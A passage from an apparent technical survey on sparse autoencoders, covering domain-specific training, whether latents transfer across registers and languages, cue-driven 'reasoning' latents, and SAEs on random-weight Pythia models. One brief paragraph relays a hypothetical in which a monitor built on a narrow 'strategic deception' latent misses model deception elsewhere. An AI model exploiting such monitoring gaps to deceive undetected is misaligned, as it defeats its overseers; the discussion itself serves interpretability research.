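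As a rough calculation, suppose a latent reduces error by the same amount each time its concept appears. If a disease appears once in 10 million tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of medical text, its latent reduces average error 1,000 times as much for an SAE trained on the medical text as for one trained on the web text.

O'Neill and colleagues collected about 195,000 medical question-answer pairs, totalling about 50 million tokens. They used them to train JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, then compared these with SAEs of the same capacity from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of general SAEs. The medical SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity, and their reconstructions damaged the models' predictions less.

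The researchers also tried to predict each SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation with a linear map. If the map predicts the error well, the error probably still contains directions that the SAE could have learned. The medical SAEs' errors were smaller and harder to predict, which fits the claim that these SAEs missed less.

The latents also had more medical labels. Published examples from a medical SAE include latents for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and injuries to the femur, while those from Gemma Scope include latents for the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". The labels in both lists predict firing equally well, with an average F1 score of 0.95, so the medical SAE's advantage in these examples is its medical content rather than the accuracy of its labels.

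Earlier results in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* support the same conclusion. The paper compared two SAEs, one trained on chat text and one on the Pile, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. On chat text, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile SAE explained 75%. On the Pile, the chat SAE explained 74% and the Pile SAE explained 81%. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the model's refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

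Text on a narrow topic can also be added to a broad corpus. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes adding synthetic text about biological weapons to an SAE's training data, because even the SAE with 34 million latents had few on the subject. Before the change, the most relevant latents concerned dangerous or illegal items in general, such as bombs and drugs. Afterwards, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts was about modifying pathogens. But synthetic passages often share phrasing, so this latent might partly depend on their style.

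These studies are good evidence that an SAE learns more detailed latents for subjects that are common in its training text. They don't show how narrow the text can safely be. The refusal study's team guessed, in reply to a reader's question, that a very narrow dataset would cause feature splitting. With few concepts to learn, an SAE of the same size might use its spare latents for niche combinations of them. In a corpus of 20 leases, "tenants in this lease" could be one such combination.

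### One exam format for every medical concept

No single document can matter much in the medical corpus, because the average question is about 256 tokens long. But 183,000 of the questions (94%) come from one collection of medical entrance exams, so the more likely problem is a latent that depends on how exams describe a disease.

O'Neill and colleagues converted all their sources to a uniform format so that the SAE would need fewer latents to represent the structure of the text. This should work, according to the derivation in the first section, because an offset that every document shares is part of the corpus mean, which the vector b can supply without any latent.

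A uniform format can also hide a latent's dependence on register, because the encoder only has to work on exam text. Suppose, for illustration, that a latent fires when its input exceeds 3. In exam text the input is usually 2, and a mention of mononucleosis raises it to 5. If the style of a patient forum lowers the input by 3, the same mention raises it only from −1 to 2, and the latent doesn't fire. A corpus of exam questions would not reveal this failure.

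The label scores can't show whether a latent is tied to exam style either, because O'Neill and colleagues wrote and tested the labels on passages from the same medical corpus. They considered only latents with at least 250 example passages, which excludes most latents tied to one question but not those tied to exam style. The examples listed for the mononucleosis latent mention the Paul Bunnell test and heterophile antibodies, which are both diagnostic clues. Someone who writes "I've had glandular fever for three weeks" has the same disease but mentions neither clue, so the latent may not activate on that sentence.

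It is also unclear how much general SAEs miss in medical text. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied general SAEs from the Gemma Scope 2 collection to MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Gemma. These SAEs left 0.28% of the variance unexplained on 100 medical prompts and 0.26% on 100 general ones. This seems to conflict with the large gap in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, but the models, SAEs and texts all differ. A few large components may also make up most of the variance, which would hide differences in the rest.

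### Adding a domain to a general SAE

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) describes SAE Boost, which keeps a general SAE and trains a small second SAE on what the first one misses. The method resembles that of the specialised SAE in the textbook experiment but uses far more data, 1 billion tokens per domain. The second SAE has 1,024 latents, about five of which are active on each token.

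The table gives the explained variance for Qwen-2.5-7B, with full fine-tuning of the general SAE for comparison. Before adaptation, the general SAE explained 0.719 of the variance on web text.

| Domain | General SAE, domain text | Boosted, domain text | Fine-tuned, domain text | Boosted, web text | Fine-tuned, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.717 | 0.448 |
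| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 | 0.719 | 0.517 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.719 | 0.515 |

Fine-tuning gave the best reconstruction in the domain but made reconstruction much worse on web text. Boosting improved in-domain reconstruction less, but did almost no harm on web text. In the textbook experiment, fine-tuning barely changed the latents, probably because each collection had at most 10 million tokens.

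Boosting also needs a lot of training. Koriagin and colleagues found that second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce the explained variance on general text by up to 31%. Poorly trained latents evidently fire on text outside their domain. A corpus of 20 documents would probably have far fewer than 100 million tokens.

Adding the second SAE for UN debates raised the average number of active latents per token from 56 to 61 on UN debates and left it at 50 on web text. As in the textbook experiment, the small effect on web text shows that the new latents are specific to the domain, but not what they represent. Latents for either peacekeeping or the formal style of UN speeches could produce this result.

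The new latents also had better labels, as measured by detection score, which is how well labels predict which passages activate a latent. The average was 0.75 for the new chemistry latents and 0.67 for a sample of the general SAE's latents. But the researchers scored the new latents on chemistry text and the general ones on web text. The chemistry text was also much more predictable. With the general SAE's reconstruction in place, the language model's prediction loss was 0.94 on chemistry text and 2.39 on web text. If the chemistry text is formulaic, its latents may be easier to label.

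An SAE can reconstruct a domain better without learning new latents. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the decoder of a general SAE. They rotated its directions towards those most active in the new domain, then adjusted them to fit a sample of about 2,000 activations. The encoder stayed the same, so every latent fired on the same tokens with the same strength as before.

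One of the tests used company financial filings. The table shows how much the language model's prediction loss changed when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's activations, so lower is better.

| SAE | GPT-2 small | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| General, unchanged | 0.0089 | 0.0170 |
| Retrained on filings | 0.0065 | 0.0261 |
| Boosted on filings | 0.0098 | 0.0152 |
| Decoder adjusted | 0.0037 | 0.0098 |

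The adjusted decoder did best on both models, although retraining and boosting each used 100 million tokens. In a second test, Lim and colleagues removed the 32 most important latents and measured how far the model's prediction fell. The adjusted decoder also slightly beat retraining on this test. The medical SAEs' labels suggest that they still learned new concepts. But a gain in reconstruction could come from better directions for old latents, new concepts or register latents, and one can't tell which from the gain alone.

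### Starting from a few examples

Someone with a small corpus can also use it to find more text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use a small set of seed texts to retrieve related passages from a much larger collection. They then fine-tune a general SAE on the retrieved text and call the result a specialised SAE. In their physics experiment, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens, about the length of one research paper, to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText.

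They compared several ways of choosing the text:

- *BM25* ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, with more weight on rare words and an adjustment for length.
- *Dense retrieval* turns the seed and each document into vectors and picks the documents with the highest cosine similarity, so it can find related text that uses different words.
- *TracIn* reranks the results of either method by whether training on a document would also reduce the SAE's loss on the seed. It computes the dot product of the two loss gradients, which is positive if a small training step on one would also help the other.

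Dense retrieval gave better reconstructions than BM25, and reranking its results with TracIn added a little more.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried a *tilted* objective, which puts more weight on the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst. If L_i is the ordinary SAE loss on example i in a batch of N, the tilted loss is

L_t = (1/t) · log[(1/N) Σ exp(t · L_i)]

The tilted loss is close to the average loss when t is near zero, and approaches the largest loss in the batch as t grows. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted loss is about 3.7 at t = 1 and 4.9 at t = 10. At t = 1, the example with a loss of 5 has about 95% of the influence on the next training step.

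The tilted objective is meant to help SAEs learn rare concepts that an average would neglect. SAEs trained with it had labels that predicted where latents fired in physics papers better than those of a general SAE fine-tuned on web text. Specialised SAEs trained with the ordinary objective did not improve on the general SAE in this way. In a corpus of 20 documents, however, the tilted objective could favour a document with strange formatting, as farthest-point sampling could, because an unusual layout can produce a high loss just as a rare concept can. The experiments don't test this case.

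The most practical result uses *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of professional biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. They then removed latents that carried gender information and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

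The specialised SAEs for this test used just five biographies as the seed, which retrieved 8 million tokens from the Pile. The *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% |
| Latents removed using general SAEs | 76.0% |
| Latents removed using specialised SAEs | 88.5% |
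| General SAEs, then retraining the classifier | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAEs, then retraining the classifier | 89.5% |

The specialised SAEs trained with the ordinary objective, not the tilted one, raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Retraining the classifier after removing the latents reduced the advantage to half a point. The method also used labels from balanced data to choose which latents to remove, so it would be harder to apply without such data.

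The result is still encouraging for a small corpus. An SAE trained on text retrieved from the Pile learned latents that worked on a separate set of biographies, so these latents can't just be artefacts of the five seeds. But the test used only one kind of text, and a latent that recognised gender only in the style of a short professional biography could have worked just as well.

### Testing in a second format

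None of these studies checks whether an individual latent activates for the same concept in different registers, such as clinical notes and patient forums. Muhamed and colleagues come closest. They tested their physics SAEs on 4.8 million tokens of physics papers and 700,000 tokens of physics instructions and answers, partly to see whether the SAEs had overfitted to the "specific template of the text".

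SAEs fine-tuned on text retrieved with BM25 did reasonably well on the papers but much worse on the instructions. Training repeatedly on the 9,200-token seed itself improved reconstruction on physics papers but worsened it on the instructions. If this run took the same 1,000 steps of 4,096 tokens as the others, it went through the seed about 445 times.

A very small corpus improved this SAE in one register but made it worse in another on the same broad subject, which is unusually direct evidence for the risk. The researchers suggest that the SAE overfitted to the structure or template of the seed. That is plausible, but the papers and instructions may also cover different parts of physics. The researchers measured the whole SAE's reconstruction, so the result doesn't show whether latents became tied to the format or whether a few became tied to individual passages.

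Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested individual latents on new corpora. They trained SAEs on embeddings of medical passages and questions, with one vector per text. The training corpus, CURE, has about 245,000 passages from academic literature. A language model labelled each latent from CURE examples and used those labels to predict where latents would fire in five other medical collections. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and firing for an SAE with 3,072 latents.

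| Collection | Kind of text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Academic literature | 0.440 |
| MIRIAD | Medical articles | 0.334 |
| NFCorpus | Nutrition questions, mostly with research papers | 0.257 |
| Bioinformatics | Stack Exchange questions, with web pages and Wikipedia | 0.290 |
| Medical sciences | Stack Exchange questions, with web pages and Wikipedia | 0.286 |
| Biology | Stack Exchange questions, with web pages and Wikipedia | 0.226 |

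The labels remained somewhat useful on every collection, so the latents can't all be specific to CURE. But every correlation fell, and register explains only a little of the fall. The average correlation was about 0.30 for the two other collections close to academic writing and 0.27 for the three with questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. That difference is much smaller than the fall from CURE to the other two collections close to academic writing.

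When Bouchacourt and Brison scored the labels, they left out every passage from the articles used to write them. This precaution stops a latent for one article from earning a high score on that article. But the SAE had trained on the CURE corpus, so some of the fall in scores may come from testing on text that was new to it. Scoring the labels on CURE articles kept out of training would separate this effect from the change of collection.

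Their training loss also included a term that ordinary SAEs lack, which pulled each question's latent values towards those of a passage that answers it. This term favours latents that fire on both a short question and an academic passage, so an ordinary SAE's latents might generalise less well.

The average doesn't identify which latents failed, and a score for one latent would be unreliable because it rests on at most three passages that activate the latent and three that don't. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly and found a similar problem in larger tests. They measured consistency with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if differences between latents persist from one test to the next and close to 0 if they don't.

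The figure for detection scores on four different corpora was 0.15 for latents from Pythia 160M and 0.41 for latents from the larger Apertus-8B. With new examples from the same corpus, it was only 0.18 and 0.07, respectively. So if a latent's score falls on a patient forum, the cause may be the register or just the examples drawn. To tell which, one would have to repeat the test on several samples from each register.

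In one example of such a failure from CURE, a question asks what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The passage with the answer recommends checking blood lipids and liver function every three months, but it never uses the word "laboratory", and the latent labelled "laboratory" didn't fire on it. The latent did fire on a passage about monitoring acne patients, which uses the word repeatedly. In these two passages, the latent responded to the word "laboratory" rather than the concept.

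## Latents labelled "reasoning" and "answerability" tested on new text

When a label matches an obvious word, as "laboratory" does, it is easy to notice if the latent depends on that word. "Reasoning" is harder to check because a passage can contain reasoning without the word "therefore", which can also appear in an advertisement with little reasoning.

Researchers have tested latents with abstract labels such as "reasoning" and "answerability" on text unlike the text that suggested the labels, and found failures. These probably occurred because the researchers chose and named the latents using a narrow set of texts, which is hard to avoid with a small corpus. A shortage of training documents is an unlikely cause, because the SAEs were pretrained on large collections.

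### Choosing latents by contrast

A common way to find latents for a concept is to run an SAE on text with the concept and text without it, then keep the latents whose activity differs most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined what this method finds for reasoning. Their reasoning text came from two collections of step-by-step answers, one to hard mathematics problems (s1K) and one to general questions, and their ordinary text came from the Pile. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them into 64-token pieces, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each piece.

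They ranked the latents by Cohen's d, a measure of how far apart two averages are:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, roughly the spread within each set. If a latent averages 3 on reasoning text and 2 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, then d is 1. If the values also follow bell curves, a random piece of reasoning text will activate the latent more than a random piece of ordinary text about 76% of the time. With a d of 0.2, this falls to about 56%. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

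The main experiments covered 14 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a reasoning collection. The top 100 latents in each configuration had an average d between 0.675 and 1.043, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well. But worked mathematics also differs from web text in subject, source and layout, and a latent for any of these could rank highly.

In the Gemma 3 models, the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 latents. That is far more than chance would give (less than one, with 16,384 latents to choose from), but most of the candidates still depended on the choice of collection.

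### Token injection

Ma and colleagues then tested whether words alone could activate the candidates. For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most in reasoning text, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods on each latent, such as putting three tokens at the start of a 64-token passage or replacing three random words, and kept the largest effect. Cohen's d here compares ordinary passages with and without the inserted tokens.

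| Effect of injection | Class | Share of the top 100, across configurations |
|---|---|---|
| d of at least 0.8 | Token-driven | 23–66% |
| d from 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 6–16% |
| d from 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 14–25% |
| d below 0.2, or not significant | Context-dependent | 10–55% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates were therefore at least weakly token-driven. The average effect ranged from 0.521 to 1.471, depending on the configuration. If the activations follow bell curves, a passage with the inserted tokens would activate the latent more than one without them about 64% of the time for the smallest average effect and 85% for the largest. The effects were weaker in two Gemma 2 models, where they averaged between 0.207 and 0.294 and about half of the candidates were context-dependent.

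Keeping the best of eight methods inflates the averages a little, but with 500 passages in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2. The comparison was with untouched passages rather than passages with unrelated tokens inserted, which is a more serious weakness because any three stray words might disturb the activations. In the one configuration with a breakdown by method, putting tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of the latents.

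In that configuration, injection raised the average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on real reasoning text. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, less than half the 144.2 on reasoning text. A few very active latents probably account for most of the close match between the averages.

### The latents that survived injection

A context-dependent latent might still respond to a style of writing that a few inserted tokens can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore tested up to 20 of these latents per configuration, 248 in total, with the help of another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It proposed a pattern that the latent might be detecting, then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

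- passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning, which counted if they activated the latent to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text;
- paraphrases of the latent's strongest reasoning passages, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

It wrote five of each per round for up to ten rounds, stopping once it had three successes of each kind. It then classified the latent using all the evidence. None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent.

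One of them, latent 163 in Gemma-3-4B, fired on passages such as a plan for explaining how image captioning works and directions for tourists who "first need to" cross a jungle and then a river. It did not fire on paraphrases that dropped this kind of wording. According to Gemini's analysis, the latent detects a grammatical pattern in which a purpose ("to reach the ruins") is followed by words for sequence and obligation.

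This is good evidence against the label "reasoning", but the latent may still have a meaning. Directions through a jungle are a plan, so "steps towards a goal" would fit both the reasoning passages and the supposed counterexamples. The paraphrases are a problem for that label too, but some also changed the content. One replaced a writer's plan for an answer with a general statement about where the work starts. A fairer test would keep the steps and their order without using "first", "then" or "need to".

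The procedure is also very strict. If a latent fires strongly on only 10% of the non-reasoning passages that Gemini writes, there is still an 89% chance of finding at least three such passages in 50 attempts. The search shows that counterexamples exist, but it doesn't measure how often a latent would be wrong on ordinary text. It would help to run the same procedure on latents with uncontroversial labels, such as Arabic script, to see how many pass.

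### Why a cue is cheap to represent

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect latents for cues. In their model, every reasoning activation has a fixed part and a variable part:

h = a·v + b·g

The direction v represents a cue that reasoning passages share, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The vector g varies from passage to passage and is spread evenly over m other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The SAE is assumed to have a latent for every direction, so without a sparsity penalty it could reconstruct h perfectly.

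As in the document-offset derivation, the L1 penalty reduces each latent value by λ/2. It also sets anything smaller than that to zero. The cue therefore keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The expected squared length that remains of the variable part is at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

For example, if a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and m = 100, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. The variable part has a typical strength of 0.1 in each direction, which is below the cutoff of 0.2, so at most 5.4% of its squared length remains. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

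A document's offset has the same advantage as the cue, because both are single fixed directions. But the theorem assumes that reasoning passages share nothing except the cue. If the language model had a fixed direction for reasoning itself, the SAE could represent it just as easily. So the theorem explains why cue latents are likely, but it doesn't rule out reasoning latents.

### Answerability and the wrong latent

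A bad result on new text can also mean that the researcher picked the wrong latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* describes a search for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered. It used five datasets:

| Dataset | Answerable example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | A passage and a question that it answers | A passage and a question that it doesn't answer |
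| IDK | Singapore reports 16 deaths; where are the deaths? | A suspect is arrested; where was the arrest? |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question with a relevant passage | A yes/no question with a passage from a similar example |
| Equations | n and v are given; what is n / v? | n and u are given; what is n × t? |
| Celebrities | The age of the actor Gerard Butler | The age of an invented person |

The researchers used 2,000 SQuAD questions to search an SAE with about 131,000 latents for single latents whose value on the last token predicted whether a question was answerable. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the whole activation vector. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the probe about 90%.

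Results on the other datasets were uneven. At layer 31, several of the latents did well on equations and a few did reasonably well on IDK and celebrities, but they did badly on BoolQ. The probe's results also varied widely and were poor on celebrities. Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference, so changes in the instructions' wording can't easily explain the failures.

Separate searches on each dataset then found a latent with over 80% accuracy in every case. Luck can't explain this, because the best of 131,000 random latents would be only about 59% accurate on the 600 celebrity questions. At layer 20, the good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities were not the ones that the SQuAD search had found, so the standard search on one dataset had missed usable latents in the SAE.

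Suppose latent A is 82% accurate on SQuAD and 52% on equations, while latent B is 77% accurate on SQuAD and 79% on equations. A search on SQuAD alone would pick A, and because A does poorly on equations, one might conclude that the SAE has no general latent for answerability. Ranking latents by the lower of their two scores would pick B, which one could then test on a third dataset.

The SAE may not have a single latent that tracks answerability on every dataset. A latent for famous names could be enough for the celebrity task, and one for symbols that appeared earlier could be enough for the equations, though neither would track answerability in general. Combining several latents from the SQuAD search improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations generally did no better than the best single latent. The results show that searching on one dataset is unreliable, but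 they leave open whether a better search would find a single latent that works on all the datasets.

### Toxicity across languages

Results for toxic language are more encouraging. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers on the latents of Gemma 2 9B to identify toxic text in five languages. They compared classifiers trained on English with those trained on each of the other languages.

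| Test language | F1, trained on the same language | F1, trained on English | Overlap of the top 20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.061 |

The overlap is the number of latents in both top-20 lists divided by the number in at least one. English and Russian therefore shared about eight of their top 20 latents, while English and Chinese shared about two. The English classifier worked quite well on Russian but poorly on Chinese, where its score was not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing on balanced data.

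Language may not be the main cause of the drop. Translating the text into English changed the transfer scores in the table by at most 0.003, and Russian did better than German, although German is much closer to English. The drop may instead come from differences between the collections in where the comments came from or what annotators considered toxic. This explanation is tentative because translation can also soften insults.

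The classifiers could use every latent in the SAE, so their success doesn't show that any particular latent transfers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a more direct test on two Qwen3 models. It ranked latents by how much more often they fired on toxic than on clean English text, and kept at most ten. It then labelled a text toxic if any of those latents fired anywhere in it, without training a classifier. The best F1 score in English was above 0.90, and the same latents worked well in many of the other 12 languages, especially in the larger model. The top latents for different languages overlapped most in the middle layers and between European languages.

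Single latents don't always transfer this well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested them on eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, including three with a change of language, and they often generalised worse than ordinary classifiers.

Success in another language is strong evidence that a latent does more than respond to particular English words, because a Chinese insult shares few tokens with an English one. But the latent could still be responding to register. If the toxic examples in every language are angry online comments, a latent for angry online comments would transfer just as well. Testing this would require polite but hateful text and rude banter that isn't hateful. Gallifant and colleagues list shifts from news to social media and from formal to informal text as future work.

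### Separating a concept from its usual words

One objection to token injection is that people express concepts in large part through words, so a latent can respond to particular tokens and still represent the concept. If someone inserts "tenant" into a recipe, a sound latent for tenants should fire. Even "wait" can be evidence that a writer is about to change course, and a language model may well represent that possibility as soon as it processes the word. Ma and colleagues accept that cues and reasoning are often linked, and they don't rule out latents that respond to both.

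How much this objection matters depends on the label. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that a test should hold constant whatever the label implies is constant. A latent labelled "changing a plan" has to keep activating when a particular word is removed, but a latent labelled as that word doesn't.

The deciding test is to vary the concept and the cue separately. The made-up firing rates below show three possible results for a latent that fires on passages where a writer says "wait" and changes plan:

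| What the latent responds to | Change of plan with "wait" | Change of plan without "wait" | "Wait" without a change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "wait" | 90% | 5% | 85% |
| A change of plan | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| "Wait" used to signal a change of plan | 90% | 5% | 10% |

Inserting "wait" into unrelated text can expose the first kind of latent, but it can't distinguish the second from the third. The third kind carries part of the concept and would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would miss most changes of plan expressed in other words, so it needs a narrower label.

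Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, ran this kind of test on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. They looked for latents for five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (abandoning one plan for another). They fixed the chosen latents and their cutoffs, then tested them on passages that kept the reasoning but not the cue words, and on passages that kept the cue words but not the reasoning.

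With the cue words removed, the backtracking latents from two ordinary token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5% of the passages. A latent from an SAE trained on the average activation of a whole passage detected 66%. The model's activations therefore contain information about backtracking that doesn't depend on the cue words and that the chosen token-level latents missed.

One of the token-level SAEs had the highest recall on the original held-out passages. A test on new documents phrased in the same way would have favoured it, even though its backtracking latent almost never worked without the cues.

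Wang and colleagues also averaged the detection rate without cues and the rejection rate for cues alone. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. A latent that never fired would score 50%, because it would miss every real example and reject every false one. The token-level SAEs may still contain better latents. The researchers selected latents using the original passages, which contained the cue words, so the search could have favoured latents that depend on them. Repeating the selection with passages without the cues included would show whether the search was at fault, as it partly was for answerability.

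Training on passage averages could make latents more likely to specialise to single documents when the corpus is small. Averaging cancels much of the variation between tokens but keeps the document's offset, which then makes up a larger share of what the SAE has to reconstruct. Another version of the method trains the SAE to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage from the same document. On 20 documents, this could reward latents that merely identify the document, as could the training term in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. Wang and colleagues trained on about 2.5 million pairs of passages, so their results don't show how serious this risk is on a small corpus.

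## Whether a latent describes the text or the model

A latent can keep its meaning on new documents without corresponding to anything the language model uses. SAE training rewards latents that help reconstruct activations, whether or not the model uses those latents. In a post on whether SAEs find the features the model learned, Stefan Heimersheim argues that features should be a property of the model "rather than the dataset", and that one should be able to recognise them from the model's weights without access to the full dataset.

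### Missing a feature and inventing one

Heimersheim objects to a latent that exists only because a concept is common in the SAE's training text, when the model doesn't use that concept. An SAE can also miss one of the model's features because its training text lacks the concept, but Heimersheim doesn't object to that.

Suppose someone trains a language model on the Pile without Wikipedia, then trains an SAE on text that includes Wikipedia. Heimersheim expects the SAE to learn latents for things like Wikipedia's citation syntax, although nothing in the model's training would have led it to develop a dedicated direction for them. The model would presumably process the citations using features it learned elsewhere, such as those for brackets and dates. The new latent would then represent a combination of features that is common in the SAE's text. A document artefact would be an extreme case,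 since the model is unlikely to have a dedicated direction for one lease.

In another of Heimersheim's examples, an SAE trained on games of Civilization and Risk might learn a latent for strategic deception, while the model itself uses a broader feature for power dynamics. Someone monitoring the model with that latent would miss deception outside those games, even if it came from the same power-dynamics feature.

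Both examples are hypothetical, but Heimersheim also proposes a test. A tester mixes five real latents with five made-up ones that have similar properties, then tries to identify the real ones using the model and perhaps a single prompt, but not the dataset. A random guess would have a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right. The test would be easy in toy networks, where the weights are visibly arranged around the features. It is not yet known whether the same is true of SAE latents in large language models.

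Training the SAE on the same text as the language model wouldn't show whether a latent describes the text or the model, because a concept can be common in that text without the model using it.

### SAEs on models with random weights

One way to measure how much the text contributes is to remove what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and later revised the paper as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

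- the ordinary *trained* model;
- a model *randomised except for its embeddings*, the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back, with every other weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- a *fully randomised* model, with random embeddings as well;
- the *step-0* model, which has Pythia's original weights from before training;
- a *control*, the trained model with a new random vector in place of a token's embedding each time the token appears.

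The SAEs had 32 active latents per token and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents from their example passages. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

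The trained and randomised models scored similarly, while the control was close to chance. Heap and colleagues also published randomly chosen latents from Pythia-6.9B, two from every fourth layer. The table gives the averages of these 16 latents for four of the versions. Entropy measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens, and is zero if the latent fires on only one token.

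| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Average label score | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Randomised except for embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Fully randomised | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Sixteen latents are too few to rank the first three versions by label score, but all three clearly differ from the control. A good label score is therefore no evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned.

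Many of the randomised models' latents fire on a single token, and a label for one token is easy to apply. The entropies suggest that this is why these models score so well. In the last layer sampled from one randomised model, a latent for the ampersand scored a perfect 1.000. The trained model's later layers have more latents that respond to many tokens with something in common, such as parts of surnames, and these latents are harder to describe. In the last two layers sampled, the trained model's latents averaged 0.71, while those of the two randomised models averaged 0.94 and 0.87.

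Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and say only that average label scores don't show the difference. Bricken and colleagues had tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. They also found many single-token latents, but couldn't make sense of most of the others, and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

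One latent from the fully randomised model shows how a single document can shape a latent's label even when the latent isn't specific to that document. Four of its five published passages contain "Ethel", either as a name or as part of "Ethelwald", and the fifth has the letters "thel" in a web address. Three of the passages are about the same woman, Ethel Phelan, and seem to come from a press release about her joining a professional association. The label describes an organisation or place "where people gather", which fits the press release much better than the name. The label still scored 0.937, perhaps because many of the test passages came from similar announcements. The latent probably responds to the letters "thel" wherever they form a token, but that token is probably rare in web text, so one announcement could dominate the examples.

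Heap and colleagues compared SAEs for Pythia-1B trained on 1 million and 1 billion tokens. The SAEs trained on fewer tokens had slightly lower label scores in the earliest layers and much lower scores in later ones.

### How text keeps its structure in a random model

Random weights don't scramble the text differently each time. Once someone has drawn them, they are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. Heap and colleagues explain the consequence with a simple model in which an activation x is a sparse combination of features z, plus a little noise:

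x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so it is just as sparse. For example, let "tenant" have the direction (1, 0) and "oven" the direction (0, 1), and let W have the rows (1, −2) and (2, 1). W changes the direction for "tenant" to (1, 2) and the direction for "oven" to (−2, 1). If only "tenant" is active, with a value of 3, the activation vector changes from (3, 0) to (3, 6), which an SAE can still reconstruct with one latent.

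This argument covers only matrix multiplication, but a transformer also has nonlinear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a nonlinear step, the outputs were fairly easy to reconstruct sparsely even when the inputs had no sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create some of the structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in the language models.

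The control breaks the first part of this chain by giving "tenant" a new vector every time it appears, so the later layers have no fixed direction to preserve.

The same reasoning probably applies to whole documents. Even with random weights, a transformer's attention layers mix information from earlier tokens into the current one, so the activations in a lease full of "tenant" and "clause" would differ from those in a recipe full of "flour" and "oven". The lease's activations could then share an offset, and an SAE could learn a latent for that offset even if the model had learned nothing about leases. Heap and colleagues didn't measure document offsets, so this is an inference.

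### SAEs with random parts

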